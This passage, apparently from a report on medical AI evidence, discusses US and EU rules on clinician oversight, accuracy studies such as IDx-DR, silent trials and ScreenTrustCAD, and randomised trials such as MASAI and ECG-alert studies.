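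These experiments probably exaggerate the effect on actual verdicts. The participants read short summaries, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses argue about what a competent radiologist would have done, and then deliberates. Many malpractice claims also settle before trial. But even radiologists who have never lost a case may change their behaviour. If they expect an override to be held against them, they protect themselves best by ordering another test for every flag, even when the probability of disease is too low to justify one. They would then defer more often for legal reasons unrelated to the patient's care.

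### The American exemption for advice that clinicians can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless an exemption applies. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic device;
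- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines;
- it supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The last condition nearly requires that a clinician be able to verify the advice. A program that reads hospital notes and suggests lupus as the cause of a patient's symptoms could meet it by pointing to the relevant entries, but not if it produced only the word "lupus".

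Software that reads X-rays, CT scans or ECGs fails the first condition, even if it explains its results clearly. A radiologist may be able to check a marked nodule in seconds, but the program that marked it is still a device. The rule depends on the kind of data the software uses, which is only a rough guide to whether a clinician can check the result. A model that predicts a rare complication from 500 entries in a patient's record may be harder to check than one that marks a broken wrist.

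The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software that gave a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Clinicians must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation. The change makes careful review more important but also less likely, because a doctor who sees one option has less reason to think about alternatives than one who sees three.

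Software that makes predictions nobody can check cannot qualify for this exemption, but it can still be legal if the developer satisfies the FDA that it is safe and effective for its intended use. The FDA has already cleared software that detects a weakly pumping heart from an ECG. The American rule is therefore sensible in principle, because either the clinician can check each recommendation or the regulator checks the system as a whole. The second option is close to the reliabilist position, since the FDA examines the track record on the clinician's behalf.

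The law is weak on advice that a clinician could review but in practice won't, because the legal test is whether the software is intended to allow review, not whether doctors do it. In the experiment with planted errors, physicians had everything they needed to reject the false diagnosis of ALS, and errors of that kind still lowered their scores. A language model can also give a fluent list of reasons that had little to do with how it reached its answer. A doctor who checks those reasons may find good support for the diagnosis without having reviewed the basis for the recommendation.

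### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union takes a different approach in its AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems whether or not their output is easy to check. Under the text of the law in European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
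- decide not to use the system, or override its output, in any particular situation;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

None of these duties requires the overseer to know whether a particular prediction is right. A cardiologist can interpret an ECG model's output correctly by knowing that, for example, 30 in 100 patients with that score have a weak heart, and can still decline to act on it. A hospital could watch for anomalies by counting how often clinicians and the model disagree, or by checking a sample of predictions with ultrasound. So a developer could probably satisfy Article 14 with a prediction that nobody can check.

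The developer can't give the cardiologist a good reason to use the right to override. If the cardiologist has no information that the model lacks, overriding it is a guess, and usually a worse one than the prediction. The right is still valuable when the clinician does have other information, such as knowing that a loose electrode spoiled the recording, or when the patient doesn't want the treatment. But it does very little to protect against hidden errors in the model, and a regulator who counted on it for that would overestimate how safe the system is.

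The duty to stay aware of automation bias has a similar weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law puts most of the responsibility on AI providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. It also finds the requirement hard to enforce. A provider can add a warning to its manual but can't control how much time a doctor has on a night shift. Planted errors misled even physicians trained to evaluate AI answers, so awareness alone is unlikely to be enough.

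Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that these products include medical devices.

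The AI Act's human oversight requirement may never apply to AI medical devices in its present form. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of the EU's medical device laws. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that, under the proposal, these devices would remain within the scope of the AI Act but would no longer have to meet its requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. The Commission could still add specific rules later. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's version of the reform largely retains the original proposal.

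If the exemption becomes law, European patients would depend mainly on the medical device rules, which require manufacturers to supply clinical evidence that a product is safe and performs as intended. Patients would lose a useful second layer of protection for predictions that clinicians can check, but the loss would matter less for predictions they can't check, because clinical evidence already provides most of the protection there.

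## Accuracy studies that check predictions against later outcomes

When experts can't tell whether a prediction is right, their opinion is a poor reference standard for it. Researchers can instead check the model against a more powerful test, or wait and see what happens to the patient. The radiologist in the CT example could learn from such studies how often a model is right when it flags a scan that looks normal.

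### Why agreement with experts is not enough

*Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) argues that medical AI research neglects treatment outcomes, and it shows that agreement with clinicians can reveal little about accuracy. Its example comes from HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark in which the language model GPT-4.1 grades other models' answers to health questions. The developers checked the grader by comparing its judgments with clinicians' and reported "clinician-level agreement". For 5,105 of the answers, GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged whether the answer was factually accurate.

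| GPT-4.1's judgment | Both clinicians said accurate | Clinicians disagreed | Both clinicians said inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| Inaccurate | 221 | 208 | 205 |

Nobody had independently established which answers were accurate. If GPT-4.1 was right every time, the clinicians were wrong whenever they differed from it, and 78.5% of their judgments were correct. If GPT-4.1 was right only in the 3,380 cases where all three agreed, its accuracy was 66.2% and the clinicians' was about 88%. Both extremes are unlikely, but they fit the table equally well, so the table can't show whether the model or the clinicians were more accurate. A larger panel of experts would cancel out some individual errors, but not those its members share.

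Clinical guidelines are a better standard than one doctor's opinion because they summarise many studies. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) turned 436 summaries of clinical guidance into thousands of invented patient cases. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 of the cases, and a language model graded the plans against the guidance. The physicians followed the guidance 50.5% of the time when working alone and 70.0% with AI recommendations. This is good evidence that AI can help doctors follow guidance, but a plan that improves on the guidance would score worse than one that repeats it.

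Kaul and Khurshid give a real example of such a plan. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen feet. Her physician realised that her diltiazem was causing the swelling, and that the furosemide she took to treat it was worsening her low potassium. The physician replaced the diltiazem and cut the furosemide, and this worked. OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites guidelines, recommended more furosemide. A grader who relied only on the guidelines might well have preferred that answer.

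### A stronger test for every patient

Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors can often prevent blindness if they find the damage early. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested IDx-DR in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). The system analyzes photographs of the back of the eye and determines whether the patient should see a specialist. No clinician reviews the photographs. The study enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten American primary care offices, where staff with four hours of training took the pictures.

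Expert photographers then took a second set of pictures, in stereo and covering more than twice as much of the retina. They also performed optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that measures the thickness of the retina. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the second set, and the majority grade was used. The reference standard still involved expert opinion, but these experts had much better information than the AI system did.

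The company that made IDx-DR funded the study, so it mattered that the company couldn't adjust anything during the study. It locked the software and its threshold before the first patient, and an outside firm held the images and results until the end. The Wisconsin readers did not know the system's results. Every participant was supposed to have the better test, whatever the system's result.

IDx-DR detected 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of the others. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, as judged by the same grading standard. Those ophthalmologists saw different patients, so the size of the system's advantage is uncertain. But a study that used the ophthalmologists' own opinions as the correct answers could not have shown any advantage.

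The choice of standard also affected the system's score. A nearly identical version had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study where experts graded the same photographs that the system read, so disease outside the frame or invisible without stereo did not count as missed. The novice photographers probably also contributed to the drop to 87.2%.

OCT showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, but the Wisconsin readers had spotted it in the photographs of only six. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19, although it gives only one result per patient, so it may have flagged some of them for other damage.

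The main bias left in this design comes from missing results. Forty people never received a complete grading. If the system had been wrong about every one of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still enough to meet the study's minimum. The system could not read the photographs of another 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. The study didn't follow patients to see whether referral saved anyone's sight.

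### Silent trials

A model with a good record may still not work on a particular hospital's patients and machines. A hospital can test this with a silent trial, which runs the model on current patients but hides its output from the clinicians treating them. Hiding the output protects patients from a faulty model. It also keeps the predictions from influencing the outcomes they are checked against. A surgeon who reads that a child will need an operation may decide to operate, and the prediction would then count as correct whether or not the child needed it.

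*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that used ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney to predict which of them had a blockage that would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on images held back from the original data. When the team ran it silently from August to December 2020, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. At the threshold the team had chosen in advance, the model flagged every kidney.

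The team first suspected that the patients had changed, since the new ones were younger and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUC to only 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85. The team then retrained the model and tested it on 202 other patients, since they had already used these patients to find the fault. The AUC was 0.91, although the model still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that did not need surgery.

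Although doctors would soon have noticed a model that flagged everyone, they might have missed a change in file format that lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.80, because no single ultrasound would have looked wrong.

The results of a silent trial are only as reliable as the reference standard used to check the predictions. In Toronto, a kidney counted as blocked if surgeons eventually operated on it, so the trial could show that the model predicted the surgeons' decisions but not that it made better ones. Other outcomes depend less on anyone's judgment. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which a model predicted the length of 1,052 admissions. Every patient had a length of stay to compare with the prediction, whatever the model had predicted, although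 doctors' discharge habits also affect how long patients stay.

Many silent trials leave out the most important comparison, which is between the model's outputs and what was clinically true of the patients. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer described making this comparison. Silent trials have no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). An international group led by Melissa McCradden is writing some, and she would like hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before adopting a model. McCradden, London and colleagues introduced the project in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (2025) and argued for testing AI where it will be used.

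### The same patients for the model and the experts

Researchers can show that a model is better than experts only if both judge similar patients. In a paired design, the model and the experts judge the same patients, so neither has easier cases. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports ScreenTrustCAD, a paired study of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital.

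Two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram independently. If any of them flagged it, two radiologists discussed it with the AI system's markings in view and decided whether to call the woman back. Women whose further imaging still looked suspicious had a biopsy. The researchers had set the AI system's threshold beforehand using 6,625 older mammograms and kept it fixed throughout.

Because every flag led to a discussion, the researchers could work out what would have happened with any combination of first readers.

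| First readers | Women called back | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 1,716 | 269 |

The AI system found about as many cancers as two radiologists together (with an uncertainty range of 7% fewer to 4% more) and led to about half as many women being called back. It flagged 19 cancers that the radiologists did not, and they flagged 23 that it did not. In a Dutch study covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), AI also missed some cancers that radiologists found and caught a similar number that they missed.

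Biopsy is a much better standard than a radiologist's opinion. A tumour that only the AI system had flagged counted as a correct prediction, even though two experienced radiologists had called the mammogram normal.

### When only flagged patients get the confirming test

Only 414 of the women in ScreenTrustCAD had a biopsy, and none of them had a mammogram that all three readers considered normal. This is verification bias, a form of the selective labels problem in which the opinions under study influence who gets the confirming test. It leaves much of the table for the AI system blank.

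| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the mammogram (3,162 women) | 246 found | 2,916 presumed |
| AI did not flag it (52,419 women) | 23 found because a radiologist flagged them; others unknown | Unknown |

Nobody can calculate the AI system's sensitivity without knowing how many cancers existed. If the system had been the only reader, the hospital would have known of only the 246 cancers it flagged and could have reported a sensitivity of 100%. Including the 23 that only the radiologists found lowers it to 91%. The researchers assumed when planning the study that screening detects about 70% of cancers. If the two radiologists detected that share, there were about 357 cancers, the radiologists and the AI system all missed 88 of them, and the AI system's sensitivity was 69%.

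Dembrower and colleagues therefore don't report sensitivity. They compare how many cancers each combination of readers found, which doesn't require knowing how many they all missed.

The "no cancer" figure in the top row is also uncertain, because most of those cases ended after a discussion, without a biopsy. The AI system alone flagged 1,898 of the mammograms. The radiologists called back 87 of these women (4.6%), and 19 of the 87 (22%) had cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that women flagged only by one radiologist were three times as likely to be called back (14.2%), but only 3.4% of those called back had cancer.

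The radiologists in the discussions seem to have been too quick to dismiss cases that only the AI system had flagged. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists leaned towards a negative decision because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing. That would make the AI system look worse than it was. If just 1% of the other 1,811 women had cancer, the system had correctly flagged another 18 tumours.

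These numbers are close to what the radiologist in the CT example needs. About 8% of all the women the AI system flagged turned out to have cancer. Of the flagged women whom both radiologists had considered normal, 1% were known to have cancer. A radiologist who used the 8% figure when disagreeing with the AI system would overestimate the risk, unless the discussions missed a great many cancers. But a 1% risk may still justify another scan.

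Following all the women would supply some of the missing information. The researchers planned to count interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds, over 23 months. But a paired study can't show which combination of readers would lead to fewer interval cancers, because all three readers assessed every woman and she received whatever care followed. That comparison requires assigning women to different kinds of screening, as the randomised trials do.

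### Predicting something that has not happened yet

Researchers can check a prediction about the future by waiting for the outcome, so patients don't need a confirming test on the day. In *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, Rothwell and colleagues ran four risk models on 112,621 British mammograms that radiologists had read as normal between 2014 and 2017. They then counted 1,225 cancers that appeared over five years.

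The models had modest AUCs of 0.65 to 0.72, but the women with the highest 4% of scores from the best models went on to have about 20% of the cancers. That is roughly 245 cancers among 4,500 women, or 5 in 100, compared with 1 in 100 overall. The women with the highest 14% of scores had about 40% of the cancers, at a rate of 3 in 100. A score in the top 4% could therefore justify an extra scan but not surgery, since about 95 in 100 of these women had no cancer diagnosis within five years.

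No radiologist had flagged any of these mammograms, so the models added information to the radiologists' readings. This doesn't show that the models were more accurate than the radiologists, because the study included only normal mammograms and so excluded every cancer that radiologists had already found and the models might have missed.

Some of the cancers counted as future cases may also have been present at the time of the scan. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI identifies interval breast cancer* describes a model whose highest 20% of scores included 42.4% of 524 later interval cancers. The model uses tumour features as well as breast density, so it may have been detecting small tumours that radiologists overlooked. This makes little difference to a woman deciding whether to have another scan, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to know how far in advance the model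 can predict cancer.

Nobody treating the women saw the scores, so the scores couldn't influence who was tested later, but other things could. A woman with a family history of breast cancer may have more scans, and one who moves abroad may disappear from the records. In a study of old images, the outcomes already exist when the analysis begins, so researchers need to fix the models and cut-offs without looking at the outcomes. *Current state of mammography-based artificial intelligence for future breast cancer risk prediction*, a systematic review, found 41 studies of such models, all retrospective. Twenty-five used machines from one manufacturer, Hologic.

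A more sensitive test can shorten the wait for outcomes. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden that uses AI to select women for an MRI scan after screening. MRI can reveal a tumour straight away instead of years later. However, women with low scores don't get a scan, so the study again has verification bias and can't show how many women with cancer the AI system failed to select.

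### How many cases are enough

A model with no known errors may not have been tested on enough cases to reveal any. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of no errors in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 cases without an error show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%. When no errors are observed, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

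| Cases without an error | Error rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row comes from the diabetic eye study. IDx-DR flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form of the disease, in which fragile new blood vessels can bleed and cause blindness. That result is encouraging, but a system that misses one in six such patients would still have about a 5% chance of flagging all 16.

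The study would have needed 300 people with proliferative retinopathy to bring the limit down to 1%. People with the condition made up about 2% of its participants, so it would have had to include about 15,000 people in total. Any other subgroup in which results might differ, such as children or patients scanned on an unusual machine, also needs 300 people of its own, however large the whole study is.

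The number of cases needed also grows with each error the model makes. With one error, it takes about 475 cases to show that the error rate is below 1%, and with two, about 630. Only patients who have the disease count toward the rate of missed disease, and ScreenTrustCAD screened more than 55,000 women to find 269 cancers. Several images of one patient also aren't independent cases. The Toronto team's original data contained 1,643 kidney examinations from only 294 children.

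### What a good record justifies

IDx-DR's record is strong enough for a primary care doctor to refer a flagged patient without looking at the photographs. If the flag is wrong, the patient spends an afternoon on an unnecessary appointment, but a specialist examines the eyes before anyone treats them. Clearing a patient is riskier. In a group where 24% have more than mild disease, as in the study, about 4% of the patients cleared would have it. Annual screening gives the system another chance to detect those cases.

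This justification applies only to adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with eye disease, to the camera and software version used in the study, and to the disease the system is designed to detect. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR cleared six of them. This was not an error, since the system was not designed to detect glaucoma, but a doctor who told those six patients that their eyes were healthy would have gone beyond the evidence.

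The Swedish result has similar limits. It applies to version 1.1.6 of one company's software, used with one make of mammography machine in women without breast implants. It also depends on the discussions in which radiologists decided to call back only 861 of the 3,162 women the AI system flagged. A clinic that used the software without these discussions might call back more than three times as many women and still find few extra cancers.

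Few products have such records. Researchers could link only 34 of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices to a registered prospective trial, according to an August 2026 analysis described in 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had one, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Some of the others will have respectable accuracy studies on stored images, which developers don't usually register as trials. But such a study would not have revealed a problem like Toronto's, where the model failed only on newly collected files.

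### Drift and updates

A model's accuracy record can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. This can happen through drift, a change in the patients, equipment or medical practice that makes current cases differ from those in the original study. For example, new software on a mammography machine can alter the images enough to change how many women a model flags.

The quickest warning sign is the flag rate, because a hospital can count flags without waiting for diagnoses. The Stockholm hospital screened about 4,000 women a month, and the AI system flagged 5.7% of them, or about 230. With only chance variation, the monthly count would usually fall between 200 and 260. If a change to the machines raised the rate to 8%, the count would rise to 320, and the hospital would notice the increase within a month.

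A loss of sensitivity is much harder to spot. The hospital found about 19 cancers a month, of which the AI system flagged 17. If its sensitivity fell from 91% to 80%, it would flag 15, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The flag rate might not change. Detecting this drift requires many months of confirmed diagnoses or pooled results from several hospitals, plus follow-up of some patients the model cleared.

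Dembrower and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there were no quality assurance protocols for detecting and correcting drift in such systems, and suggested that hospitals might have to recalibrate the threshold repeatedly. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, found many calls for monitoring but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire their models.

Updates raise the same question more abruptly, because a new version is in effect a new model with no record. The makers of IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and a narrower view. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new study they ran for it in 2023 at eight primary care sites, with publicly registered goals and analysis. A competing system, AEYE-DS,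 went through a similar process. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three prospective studies of it, with more than 1,200 patients and a reading centre as the standard. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

Running a full study for every minor update would delay improvements that benefit patients. A hospital could first run the new version on stored images with known outcomes and look at every case where its answer differs from the old version's. If the two versions agree on nearly every case, a short silent trial may be enough. This check works only if the developer did not train the new version on those images.

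### Reporting standards

Clinicians can judge whether an AI's track record applies to their own patients only if the researchers describe the study fully. Several checklists now specify what to report. TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models, and STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in which clinicians see the AI's output. For randomised trials, SPIRIT-AI covers the plans and CONSORT-AI covers the results.

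*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) puts some of these in a sequence for models that recommend heart-rhythm drugs. Developers would test the model on past patients, then at other hospitals and in later years, then silently. Small studies with clinicians and a randomised trial would follow, and monitoring would continue after the model went into use. The silent stage would also record how often patients are unlike any in the training data, which an accuracy figure alone would not show.

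Researchers don't reliably follow the checklists. *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications*, a 2026 review, covered 19 prospective studies, eight of them randomised. None fully met TRIPOD+AI, and few had tested their models on outside data. A poorly reported model may still be accurate, but a surgeon who can't find out which patients it was tested on has no good basis for deferring to it.

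## Randomised trials of relying on AI

Even a well-reported accuracy study doesn't show what clinicians do with a prediction. Radiologists may search a scan less carefully because an AI has already read it, or they may dismiss its correct flags. Finding a disease earlier also doesn't always help the patient. A randomised trial measures the combined result of these effects. Researchers randomly assign patients to ordinary care or to care that relies on the model in a specified way, and compare the two groups' outcomes. The trial tests a policy of reliance, such as using one radiologist instead of two when the model's score is low.

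Random assignment also avoids much of the selective labels problem. In an accuracy study, researchers struggle to learn how many of the patients the model cleared were ill. In a large trial, about the same number of people in each group have the disease at the start, so researchers can compare how many in each group later fall ill or die, even if nobody learns whether a particular prediction was right.

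### How MASAI used AI

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI score could show when one radiologist is enough. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% scored 10.

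The screening service deferred to the AI system only on whether to drop the second reader. A radiologist still read every mammogram and decided whether to call the woman back, or took a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. For roughly the top 1% of scores, the radiologists had instructions to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of these women, so they overrode the AI system in most of the cases it scored highest.

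The AI system still influenced the radiologists. They could see the score while they read the mammogram, and they switched on marks around suspicious areas at the end. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to bias the readers, so that they would look harder at high-risk mammograms and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. The danger is that if the system gives a tumour a low score, only one radiologist reads the mammogram, and that radiologist expects to find nothing. The trial measured the combined effect of showing the scores, adding the marks and removing the second reader, but not how much each contributed.

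The main outcome was interval cancers, including any diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The table converts these rates to counts.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
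|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false alarms.

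### Why 82 against 93 does not show a reduction

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new policy was not much worse than the old one. Before such a trial, researchers choose a margin, the largest increase in harm they would accept. In MASAI, the margin was a 20% increase in interval cancers. In a group with 93 interval cancers, that allows about 19 more, or one more for every 2,800 women screened. The margin is a value judgment about how many extra interval cancers would be acceptable in return for saving so much of the radiologists' time.

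To pass, MASAI needed the entire uncertainty range for the ratio between the two interval cancer rates to lie below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with a range of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial passed, but it would have failed if the limit had been 1.15. To show that AI reduced interval cancers, the whole range had to be below 1.00. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 per 1,000 women. In a group of this size, the range around that figure works out to between 37 fewer interval cancers and 15 more.

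Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes a 12% reduction in interval cancers. That is the best single estimate, but the trial was far too small to establish it. By a standard sample-size calculation, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

Gommers and colleagues also found fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds in the AI group. For example, interval cancers of types that tend to have a poorer prognosis numbered 43 in the AI group and 59 in the control group. This is encouraging, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

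### Whether finding more cancers helps

Most of the rise in sensitivity in MASAI came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers, which appear afterwards. Sensitivity in the trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which is 338 of 420 (80.5%) with AI and 262 of 355 (73.8%) without. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

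The two totals also differ by 65, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. Apart from chance, the extra diagnoses have two explanations. Some of these women have tumours that standard reading would have found at a later round, and they may benefit from earlier treatment. Others may have tumours that would never have harmed them. Detecting those tumours is overdiagnosis, which harms patients through unnecessary treatment and makes the screening programme look more sensitive.

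The types of tumour are mixed evidence on whether AI was mainly finding harmless disease. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. None of the 23 extra in situ cancers, which have not grown into surrounding tissue, was of the lowest grade. Hernström and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that AI was not mainly finding harmless disease. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade 1, the least aggressive grade. The number of tumours larger than 20 mm hardly differed (44 with AI, 48 without). If earlier detection is working, the AI group should have fewer large tumours at the next screening round.

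*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The review describes a similar gap in trials of AI that marks growths during a colonoscopy. In one trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it. In another trial of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. The first trial's gain came mainly from small adenomas, and neither trial measured bowel cancer.

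### Letting AI clear images alone

A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so its results can't justify the natural next step of letting AI clear low-risk mammograms with no radiologist. In the paired Stockholm study, AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, but radiologists read every mammogram there too. IDx-DR already screens for diabetic eye disease without a human reader, based on an accuracy study with a better reference standard.

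Stored mammograms with known outcomes give some idea of what AI would miss if it cleared mammograms alone. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms that pairs of radiologists had read between 2009 and 2018. MASAI used the older version, 1.7. The table uses their counts to calculate what would have happened if the system alone had cleared every mammogram it scored 1 to 7.

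| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms no radiologist would have read | 80,136 (68%) | 80,483 (68%) |
| Cancers missed that radiologists had found | 32 of 737 | 10 of 737 |
| False alarms avoided | 1,259 of 3,071 | 1,092 of 3,071 |

With the older version, the programme would have missed one more cancer for every 3,700 women screened. MASAI's margin allowed a larger increase, of one interval cancer per 2,800 women, and not every missed tumour would become an interval cancer. With the newer version, the programme would have missed one more cancer for every 12,000 women. In exchange, more than a third of the women called back unnecessarily would have avoided the worry and the extra tests.

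These figures justify running a trial, but they can't replace one, because radiologists who know that AI has removed the easy mammograms may read the remaining third differently. Larsen and colleagues also found that 99.9% of the mammograms with low scores had no cancer, which is less reassuring than it sounds because 99.2% of all the mammograms had none. A trial of AI-only clearing would need to use interval cancers as its outcome, as MASAI did, because radiologists would no longer read most of the mammograms and so could not notice cancers the system missed.

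### Heart tracings that prompt a test or a warning

Clinicians can defer more safely to models that read ECGs, because they can check the prediction with another test. The EAGLE trial in primary care tested a model that detects a weakly pumping heart. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* explains that clinicians received an email suggesting that they consider a heart ultrasound, and reminders if they neither ordered one nor gave a reason for not doing so. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that the trial covered 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients. Clinicians with the model diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% in the other group, without ordering significantly more ultrasounds.

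In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the same approach with 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan who were not under a cardiologist's care. Doctors again found more weak hearts with AI, in 1.5% of patients compared with 1.1% without it. Deaths within 30 days were almost the same, at 4.3% with AI and 4.5% without it.

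The Taiwanese doctors did not follow every alert. Only 231 of the 629 patients with an alert had an ultrasound, a slightly smaller share than among similar patients in the control group, whose doctors saw no alert. But 34% of those ultrasounds showed a weak heart, compared with 20% in the control group. Doctors who saw an alert consulted cardiologists more often, which may have helped them choose whom to test, though Tsai and colleagues looked at consultations only after noticing the pattern. Nobody knows how many of the 398 patients who had an alert but no ultrasound had a weak heart.

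According to *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a 2026 review, neither trial was designed to show that patients benefited. The argument that they benefit is that doctors can treat a weak heart. That is a good reason to order an ultrasound, but it doesn't show how many patients the earlier diagnosis helps.

A third trial did measure survival. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a team led by Chin Lin tested a model that warned doctors when a hospital patient's ECG suggested a high risk of death. The trial included 15,965 patients and 39 physicians. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that 3.6% of patients whose doctors could receive warnings died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others.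 That is about one fewer death per 140 patients. Most of the difference was among patients with high-risk ECGs, who died at a 31% lower rate if their doctors could receive warnings (uncertainty range 10% to 47%).

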